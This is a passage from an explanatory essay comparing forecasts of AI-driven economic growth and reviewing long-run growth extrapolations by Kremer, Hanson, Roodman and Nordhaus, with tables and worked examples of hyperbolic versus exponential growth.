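The economists' forecasts, Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, GATE, and Jones and Tonetti's simulations are comparable once TFP is converted into output. None of them includes new consumer goods that draw spending away from old ones, so their output corresponds to real GDP with a fixed set of products. This omission matters little for forecasts to 2030 or 2035, because people's spending changes slowly and Trammell's argument is mainly about periods of 20 years or more. The gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario therefore reflects a real disagreement about AI. The missing goods could matter a great deal for GATE's growth rates near full automation.

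Binder's yearly doubling and Forethought's estimates for robots both describe how quickly machines can build more machines, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with a GDP forecast. An economist who expects GDP to grow 10 percent a year after full automation could agree with Binder about how fast factories can multiply, but expect people to spend their money on things that factories don't make.

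Growth in AI compute isn't comparable with either kind of projection, because compute is only one input. If AI chips account for 1 percent of spending, 2.5-fold growth in chip sales adds at most about 1.5 percentage points directly to GDP growth. Any larger effect has to come from how people and firms use the chips.

The bet between MacAskill's side and Moll and Ho depends on official real GDP per person, so in principle MacAskill's side could lose even during an industrial explosion. New goods are unlikely to decide the bet, though, because it ends in 2033.

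## What does the long history of growth say about extrapolation?

The projections so far start from assumptions about what AI can do. Some researchers instead extrapolate from thousands of years of economic growth, without using any information about AI. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia. Researchers disagree about the shape of this acceleration and whether it has ended.

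### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explains the acceleration with two assumptions. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many ideas. And for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because populations grew until incomes fell back to a basic level. In symbols:

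growth rate of A = c·P

growth rate of P = (growth rate of A)/ℓ = (c/ℓ)·P

In Kremer's model, inventiveness per person is constant, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If land has a weight of one third in production, which Kremer considers generous, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually feeds 3 percent more people. The growth rate of population is then proportional to population itself, which makes growth hyperbolic.

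Kremer fits a straight line to population estimates going back a million years. The growth rate in percent comes out at about 0.52 times the population in billions:

| Period starting in | Population | Actual growth per year | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.005% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
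| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

Kremer's line, extended from 1960, implies an infinite population in about 63 years, or around 2023. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers fitted a similar curve and, presumably in jest, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026. At today's population of a little over 8 billion, Kremer's line implies growth of more than 4 percent a year, but the actual rate is about 1 percent.

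A fuller version of Kremer's model predicts this break. Population growth has a maximum rate, so incomes rise once technology improves faster than that. Above some level of income, people have fewer children and population growth slows. Wars and plagues interrupted the acceleration in the past, but Kremer attributes the recent slowdown to prosperity, so there is less reason to expect a rebound.

Kremer also tests whether more people produce more ideas. Rising seas cut off several regions from one another around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is also their order by land area and so, roughly, by initial population. The chance of the two orders matching at random is 1 in 24. This supports the theory, but four regions is a very small sample, and they also differed in other ways, such as which plants and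 animals people could domesticate.

### A series of faster eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a few long eras of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. His preferred fit to world output has three:

| Era | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
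| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The change from farming to industry is gradual in this fit, which is why output was still doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. If the next era brought a speed-up as large as earlier ones, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a newer version, Hanson suggests a doubling time measured in days. His alternative fit, a simple sum of four exponentials, allows doubling times from under three weeks to four years. Across both fits, his dates for the next transition range from 1963 to 2162, depending on what he assumes the eras have in common.

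These forecasts rely on two or three past transitions, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. The preferred fit has also done poorly as a forecast. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. The full fit implies that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Hanson's data include an allowance for better products, worth about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year, which explains less than half of the gap.

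### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returns to the hyperbola but adds chance. In simplified form, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ is mostly depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B = 0 and hyperbolic if B > 0. Kremer's line corresponds to B = 1. A shock such as an epidemic affects all later output, so the model produces a range of possible histories.

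Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55. In half of the simulated futures, output reaches infinity by 2047, and other choices of data move that date to between 2041 and 2060. He interprets the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests and could also collapse, though he doesn't expect infinite output. In a related model where production uses up natural resources, output shoots up and then falls to zero.

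The date of 2047 depends on faster growth than actually occurred. If we ignore shocks and wear, output reaches infinity in 1/(B·g) years, where g is the current growth rate. To do so by 2047, the economy would already have had to be growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.6 percent a year. Starting from that rate, the same B gives a date around 2069.

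The date also changes as data are added. When Roodman stops his series in 2000, the median date is 2031, so 19 more years of data pushed the predicted explosion back by 16 years. His model's errors follow a pattern that independent random shocks would be unlikely to produce. Output was higher than expected during the Industrial Revolution, and growth has fallen increasingly short of the model since 1960.

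### Two curves through the same points

Why can't the historical record settle which curve is right? Suppose an economy starts at 1 and reaches 2 after 50 years. An exponential, 2^(t/50), and a hyperbola, 100/(100−t), both fit:

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 4.0 | Infinite |

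The hyperbola and the exponential differ by at most about 6 percent in the first 50 years. Errors in historical data are far larger. Roodman uses an uncertainty of 25 percent for 1700 and 75 percent for AD 1. Growth rates separate the curves better, since by year 50 the hyperbola is growing 2 percent a year and the exponential 1.4 percent. But calculating a growth rate from two uncertain levels makes the errors worse. The same problem affects short series of recent data, such as those on AI chips.

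A single exponential can't fit 12,000 years of history, so the alternative to a hyperbola is a series of exponentials. Hanson's series has an average error below 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for his best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the series also has more adjustable parameters, and with enough eras it could fit almost any accelerating curve.

The ancient figures are weak evidence for either shape. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) considers six population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. Output figures add little independent information. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth. Roodman sets income per person at $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that it rose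 with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe.

Roodman raised and lowered the early figures within their stated uncertainty, which moved the median date only to 2043 or 2050. The result therefore holds up if the ancient levels are all too high or all too low, but this test doesn't show that growth was accelerating throughout. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubts that the data are good enough to tell whether growth sped up much before the Industrial Revolution. Of the alternatives to a hyperbola, he thinks the most likely is that growth in each earlier era was irregular, with a rough ceiling on its speed.

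In a comment on the essay, Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and that they may all be over. But he points out that episodes don't rule out a singularity. If each new era in Hanson's model arrived sooner and brought faster growth than the last, infinitely many eras could fit into a finite time.

### Two centuries of steady growth

The best-measured part of the record looks least like a hyperbola. Jones puts growth in US GDP per person at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and Roodman puts it at 1.7 percent a year since 1820. At Roodman's rate, income per person rose about 29-fold by 2019. If the growth rate had depended on the level of income per person with a B of 0.55, it would have risen more than sixfold.

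Catch-up growth makes world growth harder to extrapolate. Countries such as Japan grew very fast while adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, then slowed down. Roodman considers it reasonable, going by recent trends alone, to expect world growth to settle at 2.5 percent a year or less this century, as populations stop growing and more countries reach the technological frontier.

Steady growth isn't guaranteed to continue. Roodman argues that economists have no simple theory of why it has lasted, since standard models produce constant growth only when the modeller includes an input that grows at a constant rate. Population is the natural candidate for that input, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while income growth hardly changed. Jones's explanation is that longer schooling and a rising share of researchers made up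 the difference, which implies that growth could slow once those trends end.

Davidson draws a more modest lesson from the long record, that forecasts should leave some probability for growth to speed up greatly again, because it has done so before for reasons nobody fully understands. This is easier to defend than predicting a date for the next acceleration, but it gives no reason to expect one this century rather than later.

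### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs that growth had already begun to accelerate. He asked how easily information can replace other inputs and products, because cheap computing can take over a growing share of the economy only if this elasticity of substitution, σ, is above 1.

In one test, from a 2017 revision, Nordhaus finds that among 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share of spending, as in Baumol's cost disease. The opposite result would have pointed to faster but not unbounded growth, which in his model requires easy substitution in production.

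The other tests mostly concern production. If a singularity is approaching, productivity growth should speed up, capital's share of income should rise towards 100 percent, and the prices of capital goods should fall faster and faster. Futurism reports that the 2015 version found the right conditions in two of seven indicators. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post summarising the final version's six tests, reports that productivity growth was slowing and that the tests suggest no singularity before 2100.

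Newer data would change this only slightly. US productivity growth has picked up modestly since ChatGPT's release, and capital's share of income is still far below 100 percent.

The tests are good evidence that no broad acceleration was under way, but they may give little warning of one. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows 2 percent. At first it adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth, which national statistics couldn't reliably detect. Seven years later it makes up a tenth of the economy and adds 10 points. Placing a singularity after 2100 also requires extrapolating slow trends for many decades, which carries the same risk as extrapolating a hyperbola.

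### What AI would have to change

In Kremer's account, growth accelerated because higher output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Once birth rates fell, higher output no longer led to more people. The old pattern would resume only if the economy could use its output to add AI workers, in research as well as production.

Growth could accelerate even if ideas keep getting harder to find. Roodman considers an economy in which everything except natural resources grows with output, and gives those resources a weight of 10 percent. If β, which measures diminishing returns to research, is below 10, constant output is unstable and can tip into accelerating growth or collapse. He adapts Bloom and colleagues' method to his model and estimates β at about 4 for the United States. If labour were fixed as well, the limit on β would be far lower. His calculation also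 assumes σ = 1, so it leaves out the weak links that would remain if some essential tasks still needed people.

Even if the loop were fully restored, the economy wouldn't return to the old curve. The historical values of B reflect how quickly people had children, taught them and spread ideas. Companies can copy AI software almost instantly and build chips within months, but they also need electricity, factories and investors willing to pay for them. The new loop could therefore run much faster than the old one, or stall for reasons that never affected farming societies. A date such as 2047 is also a poor guide to when it might start.
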